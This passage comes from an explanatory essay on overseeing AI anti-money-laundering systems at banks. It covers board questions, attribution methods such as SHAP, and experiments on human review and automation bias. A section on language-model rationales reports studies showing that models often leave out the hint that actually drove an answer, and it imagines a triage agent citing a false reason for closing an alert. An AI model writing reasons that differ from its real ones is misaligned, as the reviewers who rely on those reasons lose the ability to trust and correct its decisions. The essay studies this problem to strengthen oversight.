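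This objection applies equally to systems that anyone can read. A bank that used fixed rules for twenty years did not know what share of laundering it caught either. Its staff could see what the rules would catch, but not how much laundering took some other form. The lack of outcome data is therefore a poor reason to go back to rules, though it does justify asking anyone who cites a model's record which cases the record includes.

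Defenders of opaque models can reply that a bank can create the missing evidence. In below-the-line testing, analysts examine a sample of cases that scored under the threshold. Testers can also plant artificial or known cases in the system to see whether it catches them. Both methods work up to a point. The invented bank's 600 missed launderers are scattered among 990,000 customers, so analysts who examined 1,000 of those customers at random would have about a 55% chance of finding none. Larger samples cost more and still depend on the analysts recognising laundering. Planted cases are cheaper and have known answers, but they test only the patterns that somebody thought to plant.

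A bank that does both for a year will have a rough estimate of how much it misses and a list of patterns it handles badly. This is far less evidence than a drug trial provides, but it is enough for a board to make decisions. Directors and compliance officers therefore need to know only how the system behaves, provided that the bank collects this evidence and somebody independent of the builders understands the mechanism well enough to say what the tests are likely to miss. The less evidence the bank has, the more it needs that person, who may be able to predict a failure that nobody has yet observed.

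Thin evidence is also a reason to compare an opaque model with a simple one. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021), which discusses models that price and hedge financial options, cites a test in which a fixed adjustment to a textbook formula beat 14 of 16 models, including every supervised neural network, when traders adjusted their positions daily. That result does not carry over to laundering, which has far worse outcome data than options do. But if a bank's gradient-boosting model finds hardly any more reportable customers than a logistic regression would, the bank gains very little by using the more opaque model.

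### What each role needs to know

Board members need to know what the system is for, roughly how much it misses and how uncertain that figure is, how a change in budget would affect it, and who has the power to stop it. They also need to be able to tell when a manager has not answered their question, but they do not need to know the name of the algorithm.

The compliance officer needs all of that in more detail. They should know which data reach the system and which do not, why the threshold is set at its current level, what the supplier changed last quarter, and which kinds of customer the system assesses poorly. They also have to be able to challenge the data scientists on the consequences of their methods, even without the expertise to dispute the methods themselves.

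The validator is the one who needs to understand how a model works, as far as anyone can. For a boosting model, the validator should be able to reproduce its scores, rebuild it with different choices and find faults in the training outcomes. Nobody at the bank can do this for a triage agent built on a rented language model, so the validator has to test the agent's behaviour much more heavily.

Analysts need to know what a score means. A score of 90 out of 100 does not mean a 90% chance of laundering unless the builders have checked that scores match actual rates of laundering. Analysts should also know what information the system lacked, such as the customer's accounts at other banks, and whom to tell when a run of alerts looks wrong.

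The following questions are for a director of the invented bank, who may answer approximately but should use their own words. The answers add some invented details.

| Question for a board member | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | It picks about 10,000 customers a month, out of a million, for analysts to examine. | It uses advanced AI to fight financial crime. |
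| What does it decide without a person? | Which 990,000 customers nobody looks at that month. | There is always a human in the loop. |
| How often are its alerts right? | 400 times in 10,000, or 4%. | It is 99% accurate. |
| How much laundering does it miss? | Our best estimate is 600 customers a month, but it could be anywhere from 120 to 1,700. | We have no evidence of missed cases. |
| What is it worst at? | Newly opened business accounts. It missed all five of our test cases. | It covers all the major risks. |
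| What would we lose by cutting alerts to 4,000? | About 100 of our 400 reports a month. | Only low-value alerts. |
| Who checks it, and can they stop it? | The validators, who report to the chief risk officer. They held up the spring update for three weeks. | Our supplier has an industry certificate. |
| What happens if it fails tonight? | The old rules keep running, and the compliance officer tells us within a day. | The system is highly resilient. |

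The compliance officer should be ready for harder ones.

| Question for a compliance officer | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What never reaches the system? | Trade documents, and payments at the broker we bought in May. | We take in all relevant data. |
| What did it learn from? | Our own reports from 2021 to 2024, so it is weak on customers we seldom examined. | Millions of data points. |
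| Why is the threshold where it is? | Our 33 analysts can read 10,000 alerts. In June we tried 2,000 more, and they produced 20 reports. | The supplier optimised it. |
| What has changed since last quarter? | A new version arrived on 14 September. We ran it beside the old one, and 300 customers lost their alerts. | Only routine updates. |
| What did it recently get badly wrong? | It missed a courier firm that the police asked about in August. The firm was two months old, and the model needs three months of history. | No system is perfect. |
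| What does it add to the old rules? | In September, 90 of our 400 reports were on customers no rule had flagged. | It cut false positives by 60%. |
| Which honest customers does it flag too often? | Recent immigrants, mainly because they send money home. We are testing a version that gives this less weight. | The model does not use nationality. |
| When would you switch it off? | If it caught fewer than half our planted cases, or a main data feed failed for two days. I can do it without asking the business. | We would escalate through the usual channels. |

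Several of the evasive answers are true, including the claim of 99% accuracy, but that figure means little because laundering is so rare. A director can test an answer by asking whether the manager could still give it if the system were failing. For example, a manager could truthfully say "We have no evidence of missed cases" at a bank that has never looked for any.

Managers can rehearse good answers too, especially if the questions are the same every year. It is worth occasionally asking to see the cases behind a figure, such as the five planted business accounts.

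### A one-page report for the board

Directors can answer such questions only if somebody sends them the right figures. The invented bank's report for September might look like this.

| Item | September | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1,000,000 customers scored | The system does not read trade documents. |
| Alerts | 10,000 | Review took 5,000 analyst hours. |
| Alerts leading to a report | 400 (4%) | Steady since June. |
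| Launderers missed | About 600 (range 120 to 1,700) | Analysts examined 5,000 random customers without alerts and found three worth reporting. |
| Planted cases | 26 of 40 caught | Missed all five that used newly opened business accounts. The head of monitoring is to fix this by December. |
| Data | One feed down for two days | Staff rescreened the affected payments on 19 September. |
| Changes | New version from the supplier | 300 customers lost their alerts. Validators have examined 50 of them. |
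| Open validation findings | Three | The oldest is seven months old, and its owner has missed two deadlines. |
| Decision needed | Raise the threshold? | Alerts would fall to 4,000, saving 3,000 hours a month. Reports would fall to 300. The compliance officer is against it. |

The estimate of missed launderers has a wide range because it is based on only three people. Another sample of the same size could easily include one or five, which would put the estimate at about 200 or 1,000. The range for recall is 19% to 77%. Without the estimate, the board would see only the 4%, though some managers will want to leave out such a vague figure. Reviewing the sample takes 2,500 hours, at half an hour a customer. Doing this once a year adds about 4% to the time analysts spend on alerts.

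The system caught 65% of the planted cases, but its estimated recall is only 40%. A gap like this is expected because testers plant patterns they already know about. A report that gave only the planted-case figure would make the system look better than it is.

The threshold decision should go in the report before the change, while the bank can still count the reportable cases it would miss. Analysts have already read the 6,000 alerts that the bank would stop raising, and 100 of them led to reports of suspicious activity. Once the threshold goes up, nobody reads those cases, so the bank's figures no longer show how many it misses.

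### How well firms understand their AI

Surveys suggest that many firms could not fill in a page like this. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had 118 respondents, 50 of them UK banks. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% complete understanding. This was largely because firms understood systems from outside suppliers less well than their own. Suppliers provided 64% of the AI uses in risk and compliance, compared with a third overall, so AML systems may well be among the less understood.

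The 34% figure for complete understanding probably overstates how well firms know how their models work. Gradient boosting was the most common model in the survey, at 32% of uses, and another 17% of uses relied on foundation models, large general-purpose models that even their makers cannot fully trace. Some of the firms that reported complete understanding probably meant that they knew what their systems did rather than how they worked, and the published results do not separate these two kinds of understanding.

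Accountability for AI was more common than understanding of it. Among firms using AI, 84% had a person accountable for their approach to it. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, and each may assume that another has asked the difficult questions.

The Bank of England published its follow-up survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The 24% figure covers only suppliers' systems, so it does not show that understanding has fallen since 2024.

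DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Firms learn how a model behaves through these checks, so without them the board and the compliance officer may both lack the knowledge they need, whatever the firm's policy requires. Berchem (2026) points out in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that participation was voluntary. Firms with embarrassing answers had less reason to take part, so the picture across the industry could be worse.

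In CCAF's survey, 48% of regulators said a lack of AI training constrained their own use of AI, and 47% cited a lack of talent. A compliance officer therefore cannot count on an examiner to notice an evasive answer.

### Training, specialists and suppliers

Skills are scarce in firms as well. In the 2024 British survey, 25% of firms called insufficient talent a large constraint on their use of AI, 32% a medium one and 24% a small one.

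Directors would probably learn more from half a day with the bank's own cases than from a course in machine learning, which would mostly cover mechanism and take time that few of them have. They could read ten alerts that led nowhere, one that led to a report, and the file on a launderer the bank missed. Then they could move the alert threshold on a copy of last month's data and see which customers the system no longer flags. Compliance officers need more time, though like directors they don't need to learn programming. They should learn to read a validation report, to tell precision from recall without hesitating, and to ask how a sample was chosen.

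Hiring a specialist solves part of the problem, but the bank can come to depend too heavily on that person. A small bank may employ one data scientist who understands the monitoring model, and that person ends up building it, explaining it and checking it. Nobody else can tell whether a confident explanation is correct, so there is no effective challenge, and if the specialist resigns, the bank loses most of what it knew about the model. An inexpensive precaution is to have a colleague reproduce last quarter's figures from the written documentation while the specialist is on holiday. If the colleague fails, the documentation is inadequate. A bank that cannot afford two specialists can hire an outside validator for a few weeks a year. Boards face a similar risk when they recruit one director with a technical background and the others stop asking questions.

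A whole firm can also lose knowledge. Cohen and colleagues mention, but do not examine, a World Economic Forum warning that people in finance may lose the skill to challenge and disagree with machine learning systems. CCAF links the loss of human oversight with "collective forgetting", and found that 55% of firms and 42% of regulators rated the loss of oversight among the main risks of AI. Firms see their own staff at work every day, so their greater concern deserves some weight.

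Reliance on the supplier is the most common weakness, judging by that 81%. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply existing rules to AI. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the regulator sees a risk that firms will depend too heavily on AI providers. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations, according to a summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

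A supplier knows how its software works better than the bank does, but it has a product to sell and may never have seen data on the bank's customers. Cohen and colleagues observe that in models built from data, the training data become an integral part of the model. A supplier's test results from a large American retail bank are therefore weak evidence of how the same software will perform at a Dutch payment company.

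Before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power, the bank should ask for the list of measurements, a description of the training data, notice of every update and the right to run its own planted cases. Some suppliers will refuse to allow planted cases in order to protect their methods, although a planted case reveals nothing about the code. If the bank buys the system anyway, it has only the supplier's word for how well the system works, and the compliance officer should say so in the board's one-page report.

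## What a model's explanations can and cannot show

Even a bank that knows little about how its supplier's software works can usually get a reason for each alert. Analysts need this reason to know where to start, and Nahimana and Gaba argue that a bank must be able to defend an alert by pointing to observable behaviour in the account. The reason may come from a model simple enough to read, from separate software that estimates how much each measurement contributed to the score, or from a language model that writes a short rationale.

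*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, points out that a bank can explain a model's output even if nobody can follow the model's inner workings. The bank then has to check that the stated reason is the actual reason for the output.

### Models simple enough to read

A readable model's calculation is itself the explanation for its result. Readable models include fixed rules, small logistic regressions, small decision trees and generalised additive models. An analyst can follow the yes-or-no questions in a small decision tree. A generalised additive model uses a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the results, so it can treat both very low and very high cash use as risky, and staff can look at the curve.

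Models quickly become unreadable as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or branching points. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system with 280 measurements that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules. Even if the system were a logistic regression, with one weight for each measurement, a person who could read every weight would still be baffled by the whole model, especially if money received over 30 days raised the score while money received over 90 days lowered it.

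Simple models can also miss combinations of signs. OCBC's developers argue that no single measurement is enough to identify a mule, but that several mild oddities together often are. A builder can add a combination such as "heavy cash use and new counterparties at once" to a logistic regression by hand, but has to think of it first.

### Sharing out a score

For models that are too complex to read, banks often use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the measurements behind it. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The Shapley value of measurement i is

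φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of measurements, and S is any group of them without i. v(S) is the model's score based only on the measurements in S, so the last bracket is the amount i adds to the score for that group. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average amount i adds over every possible order of introducing the measurements.

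Two measurements can be put in only two orders. Suppose a customer uses a lot of cash and has many new counterparties. The model's score is 0.02 with neither fact, 0.10 with heavy cash use alone, 0.06 with many new counterparties alone, and 0.50 with both.

| Order | Added by heavy cash use | Added by new counterparties |
|---|---|---|
| Cash use first | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Counterparties first | 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
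| Average (Shapley value) | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The two values, 0.26 and 0.22, add up to 0.48, which is the rise from 0.02 to 0.50. On their own, the two facts add 0.08 and 0.04. The other 0.36 appears only when they occur together, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. If the alert threshold is 0.20, neither fact alone would have raised the alert, but an analyst who sees only the two values cannot tell that.

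This can mislead an analyst. Suppose the customer is a shop that has just changed wholesalers, which explains the new counterparties. The model would score the cash alone at 0.10, but an analyst might subtract 0.22 from 0.50, get 0.28, and conclude that the cash still justifies the alert. Another model that scored the cash alone at 0.28 and the new counterparties alone at 0.24 would produce the same attributions, even though either fact would be enough for that model to raise an alert.

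A counterfactual explanation would show the difference. It gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, which here means bringing either measurement to an ordinary level. This is useful to an analyst, but a bank would be unwise to share it with customers because it would show a launderer how to avoid the next alert.

### How attributions mislead

A model usually cannot run with a measurement missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from other customers, and someone has to choose which customers. The worked example compares the shop with customers who use little cash and deal with familiar counterparties. If the bank instead compares it with other cash-heavy shops, the starting score is 0.10, heavy cash use gets an attribution of zero, and new counterparties get all of the remaining 0.40. The model, the customer and the score are the same in both cases, and both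 explanations are correct, but an analyst can't interpret either one without knowing which customers the shop was compared with.

Overlapping measurements can split the attribution for one factor and lower its rank. If the model records cash use over both 30 and 90 days and gives the two figures equal weight, each gets 0.13. New counterparties, still at 0.22, move to the top of the list although nothing about the customer has changed. OCBC calculates many of its measurements over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and its developers did not remove the overlapping ones before training. Its software passes on only the ten largest attributions for each alert. Across 400 test customers, the fifteen most influential measurements accounted for about 46% of the total attribution, so a list of ten can leave out much of it.

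Different methods also give different reasons for the same score. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) compared SHAP with two alternatives on a fraud model with 111 measurements. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, and TreeInterpreter tracks how the prediction changes at each branch of a decision tree. Each method listed its six most important measurements for every transaction. 53% of the listed measurements were the same for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, 41% for SHAP and LIME, and 23.5% for LIME and TreeInterpreter. A supplier could therefore choose whichever method gives the most presentable reasons.

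Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that small changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) tries to check explanations by comparing a payment-network model's attributions with documented laundering patterns, which earlier studies rarely did. A good match would reassure investigators, but a poor one is harder to interpret because the attributions might accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong things.

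Attributions are most useful for exposing that kind of model. At OCBC, the customer's age had more influence overall than any other measurement, and older customers were more likely to be flagged. The developers suggest that older people may be easier to recruit as mules. SHAP cannot show whether that is true, but the finding gives a validator good reason to check whether the bank is flagging older customers unfairly.

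### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can put attributions into words. OCBC's analysts found charts of raw SHAP values slow to interpret, so the bank had a language model turn them into a list of red flags with supporting evidence. Before choosing a model, the bank's developers tested three on 20 confirmed mule accounts and had evaluators score the results from 1 to 5. The model they chose scored 4.20 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness. The most common errors across the three models were exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio of money in to money out.

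All 20 test accounts belonged to money mules, so the test could not show whether the chosen model would also write a convincing case against an innocent customer. That matters because the developers cite research in which over 90% of non-experts found such narratives convincing. A bank can, however, compare such a narrative with the SHAP values it is supposed to describe.

A triage agent's rationale is harder to check because the same language model makes the decision and writes the reasons. Researchers test such reasons by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test using 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young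 cites a 2025 study that found lower rates, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

When the hint used a model's tendency to agree with the user, the average rate was 53.9%. A bank's files contain many similar hints, such as a relationship manager's note that a customer is "well known to us". An agent could close an alert because of that note but cite seasonal trade in its written rationale.

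Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, but a bank that files only an agent's final note would lose most of the acknowledgements. It should also keep the working if the supplier provides it.

More recent work still finds this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models give more faithful accounts than other language models but are far from perfect. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Rationales may therefore be least reliable on easy alerts, which a bank is likely to automate first. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026)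 found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and whether its answer was right, so a bank cannot take correct decisions as evidence that the stated reasons are genuine.

Some researchers compare a language model's stated reasons with its SHAP values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does this for predictions of bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiry. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the stated reasons as unverified claims that need this kind of check. Disagreement between the two is a useful warning, but it does not prove the stated reason false, because SHAP values can also be unreliable.

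*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes checks that suit a compliance department better. Software confirms that every record the agent cites exists, and that the amounts, dates and names in each sentence appear in the cited record. The agent's main reasons for escalating a case must also be based on a fact about the customer and either a policy or a known laundering pattern. These checks catch invented evidence, but they miss true statements that had nothing to do with the decision.

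To check whether an agent's stated reason decided the outcome, testers have to change the facts and run the case again. If an agent closed an alert because "invoices show seasonal stock purchases", a tester can remove the invoices from a copy of the file. If the agent still closes the alert, the invoices probably weren't the deciding reason. The tester should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input.

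### Customers who never get an explanation

These methods usually start from an alert. The invented bank could attach a perfect explanation to each of its 10,000 alerts and still learn nothing about the 600 launderers it missed. OCBC's system has the same gap, since it produces explanations for customers above its threshold or for a chosen number of top scorers. In tests on reviewed cases, about one in five known mules scored below the threshold.

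Software can explain a low score as easily as a high one, but someone first has to choose which customer to examine. Explaining a low score is useful once a missed launderer comes to light. For the courier firm that the police asked about, attributions might show that its short account history kept the score down, but they could not show the importance of information the model never received. Because alerts come from high scores, a compliance officer who reads only alert explanations will get a one-sided view of the system, however good the explanations are.

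### Experiments with analysts

The best experiments on whether explanations improve decisions come from fraud detection rather than AML, because a fraud team eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an early study with the Dutch bank Rabobank, found no significant difference in how well people processed alerts with and without SHAP explanations. Participants still relied heavily on the model's confidence score.

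Jesus and colleagues gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 real transactions from an online retailer, all of which the retailer's model was uncertain about. For 200 transactions, the analysts saw only the transaction data. For another 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation, with each of the three explanation methods used for 300. Half of the 1,300 transactions were fraudulent, far more than in normal work.

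In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, each of the seven groups had 500 transactions, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Two groups had sham explanations, one listing random measurements and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

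| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 38.7% |
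| With random reasons | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant reasons | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 29.9% |

In the 2021 study, analysts were less accurate when they saw the model's score. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of that accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, partly because it raised their accuracy on honest transactions. Adding real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and random explanations did about as well. The 2022 study counted ten minutes for every case an analyst escalated, so its times partly reflect how often analysts asked for help.

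Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is for laundering. Someone who approved every transaction in the 2022 experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any group of analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, and again found no benefit from explanations. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and about 39% with explanations. Each group had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the difference is seven or eight cases and could be chance.

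Both experiments relied on the same three people, and in 2022 the analysts worked through the explanation groups last, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. However, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from many fields and found similar results. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

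Amarasinghe and colleagues also found that analysts felt surer of their decisions with real explanations, although they did no better. This confidence may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also makes studies of analysts' preferences hard to rely on. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 AML professionals rated explanations that traced a path through the transactions higher than lists of measurements, but these ratings do not show that they made better decisions. OCBC's analysts said that written narratives made alerts easier to assess, but the bank did not compare them with analysts working without narratives.

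People can also undervalue explanations that improve accuracy, as Chan (2026) found in a lending experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI*. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they also avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination against non-White or female borrowers. Analysts might similarly avoid explanations if their bank rewards them for closing alerts quickly.

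Newer research on AML staff has mostly tested kinds of help other than explanations of alerts. In *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) studied 52 employees of a Georgian bank who did tasks such as tracing company ownership with or without a chatbot. Explanations may help AML analysts more than fraud analysts, since AML analysts have longer files to search, but nobody has shown this in a controlled experiment on real alerts. A bank could run one on cases it has already resolved, giving some analysts the explanations and others only the scores.

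### Explanation against performance

Finance professionals seem willing to accept less explanation. In interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), they treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential, but cost, speed and ease of understanding as adjustable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a similar view in the BIS paper, which presents their own views rather than the institution's. They want regulators to recognise openly that a more complex model may perform better but be harder to explain.

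Under the proposal, a bank should first justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Regulators could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The bank would need safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and a way to stop the model quickly. An AML department would also need other monitoring ready to take over, because stopping the model would otherwise leave customers unscreened.

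This policy is sensible, and the weak results from experiments with analysts support it, because a bank that gives up some performance for explanations may gain little. In AML, though, higher precision does not prove that the complex model is better, because a bank can also increase precision by raising the threshold.

The bank can still compare two models fairly by having each flag the same number of customers. Suppose the invented bank's current model and a logistic regression each flag 10,000 customers a month, and 7,000 are on both lists. Analysts examine the 3,000 customers that only the current model flagged and find 120 worth reporting. They find 40 among the 3,000 that only the logistic regression flagged. The current model therefore finds 80 more reportable customers a month, and the bank can weigh that gain against the loss of a readable model without knowing the total number of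 launderers.

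## Whether human review catches the system's mistakes

The BIS paper recommends human oversight as one of the safeguards for a bank whose model performs well but is hard to explain. This safeguard works only if the person reviewing the model's output notices when it is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch the system's mistakes, a reviewer needs information that did not come from the system. Suppose a triage agent closes an alert on a furniture shop and writes that the large payments were seasonal purchases of stock. An analyst who reads only that note will find a plausible explanation. They would have to open the account to see that the money went to three private individuals and none of it to a wholesaler.

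A full review at the invented bank, in which an analyst opens the account, takes half an hour. But analysts who spent two minutes on each of the agent's notes could approve 8,000 of them in about 267 hours, less than two people's monthly work. The bank could then truthfully say that a human had reviewed every alert. Frendo, chief risk and compliance officer at the online broker Deriv, writes in *AML in the age of AI* that high volumes often make human review cursory. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it.

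The reviewer also needs the skill to recognise laundering, the authority to reopen a case, and no reason to fear doing so. The Financial Stability Board wrote in its June draft that overseers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggested performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions. A bank can easily create the opposite incentive by judging analysts on alerts closed per hour, because agreeing with a closure takes seconds while disagreeing means half an hour's work and a new case to write up. If an analyst wrongly agrees with a closure, the bank will probably never find out.

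### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people both to act on a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag. The second error is more dangerous in AML because a wrongly closed alert looks like finished work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a strict way to measure the first error, taken from an earlier review. The method counts cases in which a person judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer, which leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

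The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took a little extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. If a bank's software lets reviewers approve a closure with one click but requires a long form to reopen the alert, the bank should expect them to reopen few alerts.

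In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about 700 of them in banking and the rest in human resources, to make twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. About a third chose alone. Another third saw recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its recommendations as often as the second group followed the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

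The participants had some reason to follow the discriminatory model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the model predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' checks (91.7% against 84.5% in the lending task). In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. An AML analyst whose employer wants the queue cleared is in a similar position.

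Experts doing their usual work seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for banks, although analysts who close hundreds of routine alerts a month may have little more interest in the task than online workers do.

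*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested work that resembles an analyst's, since reviewers checked court files against a list of legal requirements. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In the study, reviewers with AI help relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. They gained more from accepting correct advice than they lost from accepting bad advice, and they generally did better with the AI than either the people or the AI did alone.

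In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Analysts randomly assigned to receive AI-written evidence reports had a detection rate 28.3 percentage points higher than the others and worked 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false positives. They valued evidence on individual claims more than a verdict on the whole document. However, the experiment measured whether AI helped analysts find misconduct, not whether they would notice the AI's errors.

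Direct evidence is even scarcer in AML. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated drafts of suspicious activity reports written by the agent *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), giving them 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. These ratings do not measure how many false statements an investigator would leave in a draft before filing it.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), AI models with 80% accuracy made people's referral decisions more accurate, but people with AI help still did worse than the AI alone. The way people respond to advice also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A bank that tests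 its reviewers only in the month after launch may get a result that no longer holds by the end of the year.

An agent's closing note may distract the reviewer. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to show that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, while people accepted the AI's advice about as often as before. A bank analyst might similarly study the note and barely look at the payments.

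### Do rules on human oversight promise too much?

Ben Green made the best-known argument against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and let the organisations responsible shift the blame to the people assigned to oversee them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

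The EU's data protection supervisor takes a similar view in TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists assumptions that often turn out to be false, including that human operators have the authority to decide and that automation doesn't affect their judgement. It also uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system fails and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. An analyst who has signed thousands of two-minute approvals would be easy to blame in this way.

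The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* and describe the split of responsibility between providers and the firms using the systems as asymmetric. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed their model even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate.

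One argument for human review is that people handle some cases better than any model. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when a case is ambiguous. This is plausibly true in AML too, where an analyst can phone the branch, ask for an invoice, or remember a similar customer from last year. Green's argument also concerned government algorithms, and a bank can change its reviewers' working conditions much faster than a legislature can change a policy.

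Others accept most of the criticism and want human oversight to be tested. An article in The Parliament Magazine, for example, argues that the AI Act should require such tests. It begins with Elaine Herzberg, who was killed in 2018 by a self-driving car that had been in autonomous mode for nearly twenty minutes. The car would have satisfied a rule that merely required a human inside, but it alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Requiring tests comes close to Green's demand for evidence, and it suits AML well because a bank can test its reviewers cheaply.

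### Why regulators doubt review of individual outputs

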